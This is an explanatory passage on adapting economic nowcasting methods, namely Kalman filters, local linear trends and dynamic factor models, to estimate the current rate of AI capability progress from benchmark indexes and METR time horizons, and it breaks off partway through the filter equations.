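# Nowcasting the Rate of AI Progress with State-Space and Dynamic Factor Models

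## What a nowcast of AI progress tries to estimate

Nowcasting means estimating a quantity's present value before direct or final data on it exist. Economists borrowed it from meteorologists because the main economic statistics arrive weeks late, and central banks have to make decisions in the meantime. People who track AI progress have a similar problem. Companies and governments want to know how fast AI systems are improving now, but test scores appear at irregular intervals and from many sources, and no single score measures progress as a whole.

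Economists nowcast mainly with state-space models, which infer a hidden quantity from noisy measurements of it, and dynamic factor models, which infer the movement that many series have in common. The mathematics of both also applies outside economics. Whether they would be useful for AI depends a good deal on what the hidden quantity represents, which is much less settled for AI than for an economy.

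### Growth before the official figure

The standard case is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Statisticians compile it quarterly, and *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) puts its release about a month after the quarter ends in the United States and two to three weeks later than that in the euro area. Other data come out sooner. Business surveys appear within the month they cover, industrial production figures follow a month later, and financial prices change daily. A nowcast uses these early series to estimate GDP growth and is revised with each new release.

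The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's model, for example, starts estimating each quarter's GDP growth about 90 days before the first official figure and updates six or seven times a month, according to the bank's *GDPNow* page. Its last estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of 3.3%, as EconoTimes reported in *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Rises to 3.1% for Q4 2026 U.S. Growth* (2026). On 29 October, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) published its first figure, 3.4%, in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The nowcast was within 0.1 percentage points of the official figure until 25 November, when the BEA raised that figure to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), mostly because investment and consumer spending had been stronger than it first estimated.

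The model's error was therefore 0.1 or 1.0 points, depending on which official number is used. The Atlanta Fed measures the model's error against the first official number. EconoTimes found an average gap of 1.4 points from the latest official figures over the last six completed quarters, though some of that must come from the BEA's revisions.

The statistics behind these estimates go back to work on the business cycle. In late 1937 Wesley Mitchell, Arthur Burns and colleagues at the National Bureau of Economic Research listed series that lead, accompany or trail the cycle, and for fifty years people followed indexes built from that list without a precise account of what they measured. *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1989) supplied one. It posited a single unobserved variable, "the state of the economy", and inferred it from four monthly series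 (industrial production, personal income, sales and hours worked) with the Kalman filter, a rule that updates an estimate each time a measurement arrives. In 2005 Martin Evans used similar methods to update a GDP estimate with each data release, but with a limited number of series. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007; journal version 2008) handled about two hundred by summarising them in a few common factors. The Federal Reserve Board had begun to implement this model in 2003, and the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund later adopted versions of it. The New York Fed launched its own in April 2016. According to *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023), the bank suspended it in September 2021, after the pandemic had caused extreme readings in many of the input series, and brought it back in 2023 in a form that tolerates such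 readings better. GDPNow, a related model, instead forecasts 13 components of GDP and adds them up much as the BEA does.

Economists tend to compare nowcasts side by side. The day before the October release, Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026) charted three nowcasts together with a survey of forecasters. Bańbura and colleagues report that nowcasting models beat a naive assumption of constant growth by a substantial margin only at very short horizons, especially for the current quarter. This finding should temper expectations for nowcasts in other fields.

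### Level, rate and acceleration

People discussing AI progress often conflate three quantities. The level of capability is how good the best systems are on a given date. The progress rate is the slope of that level over time, for example in index points per year. Acceleration is the change in the rate over time. The claim that models have become astonishingly good is about the level, and would still be true if the rate had halved.

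*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models on one capability scale and finds that the frontier, meaning models that set a new best when released, rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 every year. This rate is an average over the whole sample, while a nowcast estimates the slope at the end of it. The two can differ. For example, a forecast made in September 2024 from the same kind of data would have slightly underestimated what followed. A claim of acceleration also has a definite meaning only on a specified scale, because a straight line on Epoch AI's capability index may be a curve on METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete).

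The rate of AI progress attracts so much attention because of a possible feedback loop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems could find software improvements that make AI systems more capable, which would then find further improvements. AI systems can be highly capable without such a loop, but a strong loop should raise the rate unless shortages of computing power or the difficulty of fitting AI into real research hold it back. Chan and colleagues think both could. They also point out that retraining workers or writing sensible regulation takes years and may not speed up along with AI, so a faster rate would leave less time for both.

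Even a perfectly known rate of progress would not reveal its cause. Progress could speed up because companies had bought far more computing power. It could also hold steady while AI took over a growing share of the research, if the remaining problems were getting harder. Chan and colleagues therefore propose tracking researchers' time, headcount, and the division of spending between people and computers alongside the pace of progress.

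The rate is also much harder to estimate than the level, for reasons of plain arithmetic. Suppose each reading $y$ of the level has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and readings come at intervals of $\Delta$ years. Two readings give an estimate of the rate, and three give an estimate of the acceleration:

$$\hat r=\frac{y_2-y_1}{\Delta},\quad \operatorname{sd}(\hat r)=\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta};\qquad \hat a=\frac{y_3-2y_2+y_1}{\Delta^2},\quad \operatorname{sd}(\hat a)=\frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}{\Delta^2}.$$

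Take an error of 0.1 units per reading, a purely illustrative figure, on a scale where the frontier moves 0.55 units a year.

| Gap between readings | Error in the rate (units per year) | Error in the acceleration (units per year, per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.57 | 3.9 |
| 6 months | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 12 months | 0.14 | 0.24 |

With readings three months apart, the error in the estimated rate is as large as the rate itself. Wider gaps reduce the error, but the estimate then describes the average over a longer period, much of it already past. Acceleration is poorly estimated at every spacing. Even with yearly readings, a doubling of the rate from one year to the next would show up as a change of only a little over two standard errors. Real estimators use far more than three readings, which helps, but they still face a tradeoff between noise and staleness.

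*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) argues that a plateau was a highly plausible alternative to continued exponential growth. It acknowledges that its models have more parameters than the exponential fit and that, because there was so little data, they could be judged only on the data used to fit them. Later releases have been evidence against the plateau, but it is still difficult to tell two such curves apart near the end of a short series.

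### Speed from noisy positions

A car with a broken speedometer illustrates the state-space idea. A satellite receiver reports the car's position once a second, with an error of about ten metres. At a steady 25 metres per second, the distance between two successive readings is 25 metres give or take 14, which is too noisy to be a useful estimate of speed. Averaging over a full minute removes most of the noise, but the estimate then takes up to a minute to reflect hard braking.

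A state-space model handles this with two equations, which *Kalman filter* (Hamaker and Berkhout, 2025) calls the transition equation and the measurement equation. For the car, the transition equation sets the next position equal to the present position plus the distance covered at the present speed, and lets the speed drift a little. The measurement equation sets each reading equal to the true position plus an error. Position and speed together are the latent state, which nobody observes directly.

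The Kalman filter then repeats a short cycle. It uses its current estimates of position and speed to predict the next reading, then compares that prediction with the actual reading. The difference is called the innovation. Some of it is probably receiver error, and some may arise because the car is further along or moving faster than estimated. The filter divides the innovation among these explanations according to the assumed sizes of the receiver errors and the drift in speed. One reading twelve metres ahead of its predicted position therefore barely changes the speed estimate, but ten in a row change it a lot. In a tunnel there are no readings, so the filter projects the car's position forward at the last estimated speed, and the uncertainty grows until the car comes out. Engineers used this method to track the Apollo spacecraft, and self-driving cars use it to combine data from several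 sensors.

For AI, the car's position corresponds to the level of capability and its speed to the rate of progress. The satellite readings correspond to test results for new models, and the tunnel to a stretch of months without a new frontier model. AI data are somewhat less reliable than satellite readings, because a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) can easily suit one company's training methods better than another's.

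### Awkward data

Economists adopted these tools to handle untidy data, and AI data are untidy in many of the same ways. Companies release models when they are ready, so readings come in clusters with gaps between them. Some relevant series, such as company accounts, come out quarterly and others yearly. Some series run up to last week while others end months earlier, so the dataset ends in what economists call a ragged edge. In Giannone and colleagues' method, a series with no value for a given month gets no weight in that month's estimate.

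AI benchmarks stop being informative once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that this often happens within several months. The problem is much rarer in economics, where a measure like industrial production remains informative as factories become more productive. In the data used by *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, no benchmark scored every model, and benchmarks saturated and dropped out within the period covered. The paper therefore estimates one capability number per model from all the scores jointly, using ten benchmarks to link older and newer models.

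Scores estimated this way are later revised, as GDP estimates are. The procedure in *The Price of Intelligence* pulls each uncertain estimate toward the average for models released in the same month, and pulls the least precise estimates most. A new model with few scores therefore starts close to that average and can move away from it as results accumulate. This lack of early evidence is a problem for a nowcast because the newest models have the most bearing on the present rate.

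### No official figure

GDP nowcasters can measure their error every quarter, when the official figure is released. Almuzara and colleagues reran the New York Fed's model on the data available at each past date. For 2006 to 2019, its mean squared error against the first official figure was 2.2 two months before the release and 1.3 the day before. For the first quarter of 2022, the final nowcast was growth of 4.1%, but the first official figure was a decline of 1.4%.

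AI has no equivalent of the BEA to publish a final figure for how much it improved last quarter, and the existing capability indexes are themselves estimates from the same benchmark scores that a nowcast would use. One can still check how well a nowcast predicts the next score, but this is a weak test of the estimated rate. On the scale used above, an error of 0.2 units a year in the rate would change the predicted level of an AI model released one month later by less than 0.02 units, which an error of 0.1 per reading would hide. A method could therefore predict scores fairly well for a long time with the wrong rate.

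Giannone and colleagues distinguish a nowcast of GDP from a coincident index of economic activity. The nowcast estimates a number that someone will later publish. A coincident index summarises series that move together, and no such number exists for it. A nowcast of AI progress would share its name and much of its mathematics with the GDP nowcast, but by this distinction it is a coincident index. Stock and Watson's question about the older indexes therefore applies to it too: "with what are the coincident indicators coincident?"

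Stock and Watson defined the state of the economy as whatever makes the series move together. By this definition, a drought that ruins the harvest but doesn't affect other sectors or unemployment is not a recession, even though it lowers total output. An AI equivalent, in the opposite direction, might be a jump on one coding benchmark after a company has trained heavily on similar tasks. If no other series moves, the common factor should hardly move either. The definition is sensible, but it makes progress whatever the chosen series share, so a different choice of series gives a different quantity. Stock and Watson could at least compare their index with measures outside the model. It closely tracked the Commerce Department's existing index, and its growth was highly correlated with growth in gross national product, a measure similar to GDP.

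*One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied factor analysis to AI benchmarks and found a dominant factor that tracks models' release dates, with an $R^2$ of 0.505. Adjusting the scores for release date cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval around the drop, −5.3 to +32.7 points, includes zero. This gives some support to the idea that benchmarks share a common movement. However, the analysis is static. It doesn't model how the factor changes from month to month, so it doesn't estimate a rate of progress.

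The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* is updated monthly and tracks twelve economic series, such as productivity growth and capital's share of income, for signs of explosive growth driven by AI. It compares each series with its own past but does not combine them into one underlying rate. In mid-2026, the lab rated seven of the twelve as neutral and saw no decisive evidence of takeoff. The tracker covers AI's effect on the economy, which could trail AI capability by years.

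Searches of the preprint literature in December 2026 found no nowcast of AI progress that used a dynamic factor model or Kalman filter, though one may exist inside a company or in a research note outside that literature. Anyone building one now has to take the method from economics and the AI evidence from simpler estimators, mostly lines fitted to scores. A good record on GDP is not evidence that the same model would work on AI benchmarks.

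## Choosing the data series and putting them on a usable scale

There is no official figure for AI progress, so anyone who builds a nowcast of it decides what the nowcast measures by choosing its inputs. Aggregates of benchmark scores and the time horizons published by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measure capability directly. The other obvious candidates are causes or consequences of capability, each with its own delay.

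| Series | What it measures | How often it appears | Timing relative to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark aggregate | How well a model scores across many tests | After most notable releases | Coincides |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | Irregularly, and never for some models | Coincides, but comes out late |
| Training compute | The number of calculations a company spends on training a model | Irregularly, mostly as outside estimates | Leads by some months |
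| Quality-adjusted price | The cost of a fixed level of capability | Monthly at best | Coincides or lags slightly |
| Revenue | What customers pay for AI | Quarterly at listed companies | Lags |
| AI use inside labs | How much research AI does or speeds up | No regular series | Lags one generation of models and leads the next |

### Causes and consequences

Training compute should be a leading indicator of capability because a company uses it months before releasing the model. Few companies publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it from hardware and training time. The capability gained from a given amount of compute also changes. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes several changes that came within a few months of each other around the first reasoning models in 2024, including more compute for answering questions and more reliance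 on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It finds that capability growth sped up at about the same time. A nowcast fitted to the earlier relationship between training compute and benchmark scores would probably have missed some of this acceleration.

Prices need adjusting for quality before they are of much use. If a company replaces its model with a better one at the same price, the list price stays put even though customers get more for their money. A standard correction, which statistical agencies have long used for computers, is a regression of price on quality and date:

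$$\ln p_m=\delta_t+\gamma\,C_m+\varepsilon_m$$

Here $p_m$ is the price of model $m$, $C_m$ is its capability score, $\gamma$ is the price premium for capability, and $\delta_t$ is the price level in month $t$ after allowing for capability. If $\delta_t$ falls by 0.1, the same capability has become about 10% cheaper. *The Price of Intelligence* takes its capability numbers from benchmark scores, so errors in the scores carry over into its price index. Combining such an index with a benchmark aggregate therefore counts some of the same evidence twice. Prices also fall for reasons that have little to do with capability, such as cheaper chips or a price war.

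Revenue comes later still, because customers need time to adopt a new model and reorganise their work around it. Revenue is also price multiplied by quantity, so a company can sell far more AI work without earning more if its prices fall fast enough.

Data on AI use inside labs would be the most interesting, because they bear on whether AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders mostly can't get them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high degree of access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations. The usual measure of AI's help, the time a developer takes per task with and without it, is becoming less reliable because many developers now run AI agents on several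 tasks at once, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes.

For now, a nowcast of capability has to rely on the direct measures, perhaps with compute as an early signal. Prices and revenue would be more useful as an outside check than as inputs.

### From many benchmarks to one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the statistical model behind it:

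$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The left side is the share of benchmark $b$ that model $m$ gets right. $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale, so only the gap between them matters. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes difficulty, and it is larger when the questions are more similar in difficulty. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, so scores flatten out near the bottom and the top, as they do on real benchmarks. Psychologists use similar models, called item response theory, to compare people who have taken different exams.

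Overlap between benchmarks lets the fit compare models that share no benchmark. Suppose an old model has scores on benchmarks A and B, and a new one has scores on B and C. Their results on B indicate how far apart the models are, and their other scores then help place A and C on the same scale. In practice, all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes are fitted at once by bringing predicted scores as close as possible to actual ones, with a small penalty on large values.

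The dataset had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs were missing. It excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they provide little information about how the tests relate. Epoch ran some of the tests itself in a consistent setup and collected the other scores from outside sources. The software around a model often differs between outside testers, which adds error unrelated to the model.

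The formula alone doesn't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty also leaves the predictions unchanged. These identifiability problems would make the results of two separate fits impossible to compare, so the paper anchors the scale to one benchmark, WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch's published index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is near 130 and GPT-5 near 150, which makes 0.55 units a year very roughly 15 index points a year.

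The scale is least reliable at the top, where a nowcast needs it most. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so nearly all the scores come from the flat start of the S-curve, and according to the paper, the fit probably overestimates how hard these tests are. If so, it also overestimates the ability of the first models to do well on them.

The single number also hides some specialisation. Claude models do better than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests vision, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. The apparent rate of progress can therefore depend on which company holds the lead. A high ECI does not necessarily mean that a model does well on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none, including the two at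 the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

A Kalman filter also needs an estimate of how uncertain each reading is. The paper's error bars come from moving one model's capability until the overall fit gets 5% worse, which is a useful sensitivity check but not a standard error. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives better-justified uncertainty. The errors can also be lopsided. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which extends nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it.

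### Human time as a ruler

METR measures capability in human working time instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then has an AI agent attempt every task six times and fits a curve to the results:

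$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a-k\log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human $t$ minutes, $a$ reflects the agent's ability, and $k$ is how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{a/k}$ minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, which is usually much less.

The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI agent. An agent running GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and is inconsistent on the rest.

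In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined the link between task length and difficulty more closely, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian's October reanalysis replaces $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve that can only rise and has the same shape for every AI. The fuller version also lets each task's difficulty vary around the curve. The new models predicted success on held-out data better than the baseline.

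The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's estimated horizon of 4 minutes is in the flat stretch.

If an AI's ability grows at a steady pace, its true horizon will double several times in quick succession as it crosses this stretch, then grow more slowly. Anyone tracking the doubling time would mistake this for a spurt in ability. A slope ratio that used that period as its "before" period would also understate any real speed-up afterwards. The straight-line fit hides some of this because it makes the horizon rise evenly with estimated ability, but its horizons are wrong inside the stretch. For a nowcast, it is safer to convert horizons to difficulty using the curve and track that, though difficulty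 is a less convenient unit. None of this disproves the long-run exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute.

The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the calculation and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor shifts a logarithmic trend up or down without changing its slope, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would bend the trend, which could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for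 this.

The newest readings are the noisiest. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR needs at least one or two weeks for each evaluation and skips some models. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the last point on the chart is from May 2026.

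METR has kept evaluating newer public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Their November update has one appendix on diagnostics for time horizons and another on a separate modelling method abbreviated MCI. If a new measure replaces time horizons as METR's running series, a nowcast would need models scored on both measures to join the two series, for the same reason that the ECI needs overlapping benchmarks.

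The ECI and time horizons do broadly agree. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a line fitted to about 60% of the models METR had measured, and checked on the rest, predicts the logarithm of the horizon from the capability score with an $R^2$ of 0.85:

$$\text{time horizon in minutes}\approx e^{\,3.69\,C_m-4.58}$$

For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. The same method gave a median $R^2$ of 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The aggregate clearly contains information that a typical single benchmark doesn't.

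### The scale problem

In a hypothetical example, the frontier gains exactly 0.55 units a year and is measured on one benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3.

| Year | Capability | Benchmark score | Log-odds of the score | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 16% | −1.65 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 2.00 | 50% | 0.00 | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 2.55 | 84% | 1.65 | 2 hours |
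| 4 | 3.10 | 96% | 3.30 | 16 hours |

Over three years, the benchmark score rises by 34 points, then 34, then only 12, which could suggest that AI progress is slowing. Over the same period, the time horizon measured in hours grows faster and faster. The log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, also called the logit) rise by 1.65 every year, and the logarithm of the horizon also rises steadily. The same models can therefore appear to show a slowdown, a takeoff or nothing unusual, depending on the measure and scale used.

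Acceleration suffers more than the rate does. If $y=g(C)$ is a rescaled version of capability, then

$$\dot y=g'(C)\,\dot C,\qquad \ddot y=g'(C)\,\ddot C+g''(C)\,\dot C^2,$$

where one dot means a rate of change over time and two dots mean an acceleration. The last term depends only on the curvature of the scale and the speed of progress. Unless the scale is a straight-line version of $C$, it is there even when true acceleration, $\ddot C$, is zero.

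Some critics conclude from this that AI capability has no good y-axis. They argue that benchmarks can rank models, but nobody knows whether two equal steps on a chart are equal improvements. The even spacing of the ECI comes from the choice of $\sigma$, and a different S-curve might fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Hours are defined independently of the statistical model, but treating capability as proportional to them gives odd results. Cotra puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. On that scale, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids this result, but using a log scale is also a choice.

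The critics' most serious point is that the tests change along with the models. People write new benchmarks to separate the current best systems, and many of the harder maths and coding tests came out at about the same time as reasoning models, which are good at those subjects. METR's suite also joins short tasks to longer ones from a different collection. If the newer tests separate models of similar ability more sharply, both measures could show a speed-up in 2024 that came partly from the change in tests.

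The best reply gives up on an absolute rate and defends something narrower. Suppose progress suddenly gets faster at some date. On any smooth rescaling, the rate just before and the rate just after are both multiplied by $g'(C)$, which has the same value on both sides because the level hasn't jumped. It cancels:

$$\frac{g'(C)\,\dot C_{\text{after}}}{g'(C)\,\dot C_{\text{before}}}=\frac{\dot C_{\text{after}}}{\dot C_{\text{before}}}$$

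A smooth change of scale therefore preserves an abrupt change in the rate and the ratio of the slopes before and after it, but not a gradual acceleration. The result fails if the scale has a kink, like the one at 30 minutes of human time. It also holds exactly only at the moment of the change, and noisy data require months of readings on either side, during which $g'(C)$ can drift. Epoch found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in level along with a steeper trend, and after a jump the values of $g'(C)$ on the two sides are no longer quite equal.

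The reply doesn't fully answer the worry about changing tests. The only real defence is to recompute the rate from a fixed set of benchmarks and check whether the change remains.

The nowcast is better run on the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon, because past progress on these scales is close to a straight line. A model with a slowly drifting slope therefore has a fair chance of fitting, and any departure can be measured against a stable trend. Raw benchmark scores are a poor choice because they level off near 100%, so each saturated test would show up as a slowdown in progress.

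### Which models count

Most scores belong to models that were never at the frontier, so anyone building a nowcast has to choose which scores to include. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to see whether the choice mattered.

| Mode | What goes in | Difficulty for a nowcast |
|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Every model that beat all earlier scores when it came out | Favours models with lucky measurements |
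| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants | Misses records by other companies |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far, repeated each day until a model beats it | Counts one measurement many times |
| Daily interpolation | A straight line between one record and the next | Needs the next record to fill the gap |

Epoch's broad conclusions held up in all four modes. But Epoch fitted curves to several years of history, and a running estimate is more sensitive to the end of the series.

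Daily interpolation is sensible for historical data because it stops a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress, which is why Epoch included it. In real time, though, today's value can't be interpolated until somebody releases the next record. Testing a nowcast on interpolated data would therefore use information that wasn't yet available, making its results look better than they should.

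The daily maximum is available in real time, but it is flat between records. If a new model scores 155 and nobody beats it for 90 days, the dataset contains 90 readings of 155. A filter that treated these as independent measurements would estimate the level with very little uncertainty and push its estimate of the rate towards zero, only because no company had released a better model. The next record would then look like a sudden burst of progress.

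That leaves records and named releases, which enter once each on the day they happen. Records track the frontier, which is what people want to know about, but a running maximum picks out errors as well as good models. The basic Kalman filter assumes that measurement errors average zero and are independent, and its uncertainty bands assume that they are symmetric. If two companies release equally good models and a tester measures each with an error of standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the higher score is on average $0.56\,\sigma_e$ too high. With five equally good models, the highest is about $1.16\,\sigma_e$ too high. A model that a tester underrates never enters the series, so underestimates don't cancel this bias.

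A constant bias would not affect the rate, since it would raise the whole line equally. But the bias grows as competition gets closer. With the illustrative error of 0.1 units used earlier, if the number of equally good leading models rises from two to five in a year, the maximum rises by 0.06 units from luck alone. That is about a tenth of the 0.55 units that the frontier really moves in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found close competition in practice, with the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other.

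Errors in a record series also affect later readings. If a tester overrates a record by 0.1 units, true progress takes about two months to catch up, and good models released in the meantime don't show up in the series. The result is a false jump followed by a false lull, and a filter designed for independent errors will react to both.

A better approach is to give the filter every major release near the frontier, whether or not it set a record, and to give each release its own error variance. Epoch's named releases come close to this, though anyone using them today should probably add the leading Chinese companies. A model can then score low because the tester underrated it or because its company is behind. A company that is behind stays behind for a while, so the filter can estimate a persistent gap for each company and treat only the remainder as measurement error. Public data can't cover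 unreleased models, and Anthropic's internal version of the index, the AECI, covers only Anthropic's own models.

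## Tracking the growth rate of one series with a Kalman filter

A nowcast of AI progress can start from a single series, such as the ECI, and estimate its current growth rate. The example here is a made-up index whose true level rises by 15 points a year (1.25 a month), roughly the long-run pace of the real ECI. A tester measures it once a month, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points, about what the published interval around Gemini 3 Pro's score suggests. Real models don't come out monthly, but the filter can handle a missing month by skipping one of its steps.

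### The smooth trend

The model behind the filter is a local linear trend, a line whose slope can drift. In its smooth form it has one measurement equation and two transition equations:

$$y_t=m_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad m_t=m_{t-1}+r_{t-1},\qquad r_t=r_{t-1}+\zeta_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the reading in month $t$, $m_t$ is the true level, $r_t$ is the slope in points per month, $\varepsilon_t$ is the error in the reading, and $\zeta_t$ is the shock that makes the slope drift. These are the car's equations with the slope in place of the speed.

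The model has two variances. The variance of $\varepsilon_t$, written $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, describes how far readings scatter around the true level, and in the example it is $2^2=4$. The variance of $\zeta_t$, written $\sigma_\zeta^2$, describes how much the true rate changes from one month to the next. Their ratio $q=\sigma_\zeta^2/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. (Some economists use the ratio of standard deviations instead, so published values need care.)

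Monthly slope shocks are easier to interpret as a yearly drift, which is how far the annual rate typically moves over a year. Twelve independent shocks add up to a change with standard deviation $\sqrt{12}\,\sigma_\zeta$ points per month, so the yearly drift is $12\sqrt{12}\,\sigma_\zeta\approx 41.6\,\sigma_\zeta$ points per year.

The model's forecast is always a straight line at the current estimated slope, because it has no term that pulls the slope back towards an average or pushes it up. Any acceleration therefore has to come from the data.

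Other trend models differ in which shocks they allow:

| Model | Shocks to the level | Shocks to the slope | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed straight line | No | No | One rate applies to the whole history |
| Random walk with drift | Yes | No | The level jumps around, but the underlying rate is constant |
| Smooth trend | No | Yes | The rate drifts, and the level never jumps |
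| General local linear trend | Yes | Yes | The level can jump and the rate can drift |

Analysts usually fit AI trends with a fixed line, which assumes that the rate never changes. Under that assumption, every old reading is as informative about today's rate as a new one, and the stated error shrinks toward zero as readings accumulate. In the example, a fitted line gives the annual rate to within 2.0 points (one standard deviation) after 12 readings, 0.7 after 24 and 0.4 after 36. QuantEcon's *Another Look at the Kalman Filter* shows the same effect with a firm that infers a worker's permanent level of effort from the worker's output. The variance of the firm's estimate falls from 4 to about 0.004 over a hundred periods. Such a small variance is correct if the quantity really is permanent, but whether the rate of AI progress is constant is the question under study.

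*Kalman Filtering and Smoothing for Improving Precision in Horvitz–Thompson Estimation* (Lee, Rempala and Schnell, 2026) used the general form to track COVID-19 among students at Ohio State University. It added a shock $\eta_t$ to the level equation, $m_t=m_{t-1}+r_{t-1}+\eta_t$. In an AI index, such a shock would be a one-off jump in capability, like the one Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived. The smooth form omits this shock, so it treats a jump as measurement error, faster progress or, usually, some of each. That is a drawback, but the general form has three variances to estimate, which is a lot for a series of 15 to 30 readings.

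The smooth form is also the model behind the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which has long been a standard way in economics to separate the trend in GDP from the business cycle (Buncic, 2020, *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate*). The filter's smoothing parameter is $1/q$, and economists often set it to 1,600 for quarterly data.

### One cycle of the filter

Between readings, the filter keeps five numbers: its estimates of the level and the slope, the variance of the error in each, and the covariance between the two errors. The covariance lets a reading of the level correct the slope estimate, even though the slope is never measured directly. If the slope estimate has been too low for some months, the level estimate is probably too low as well, because the filter used that slope to project the level. The two errors therefore tend to have the same sign, so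 a reading above the projected level raises both estimates.

Each month, the filter goes through the same cycle as for the car, but it also updates its uncertainty at each step.

1. **Predict.** Add the slope to the level and leave the slope alone. Uncertainty grows, partly because the slope may be wrong and partly because it may have changed.
2. **Compare.** Work out the innovation, and how large an innovation to expect given the uncertainty in the prediction and the error in the reading.
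3. **Update.** Move the level and the slope by a share of the innovation. These shares are the gains. Uncertainty shrinks, because the filter has new information.

In symbols, a hat marks an estimate and a superscript minus marks a value before the new reading. $V_m$ and $V_r$ are the error variances of the level and the slope, and $V_{mr}$ is their covariance. The prediction step is

$$\hat m^-=\hat m+\hat r,\qquad \hat r^-=\hat r,$$
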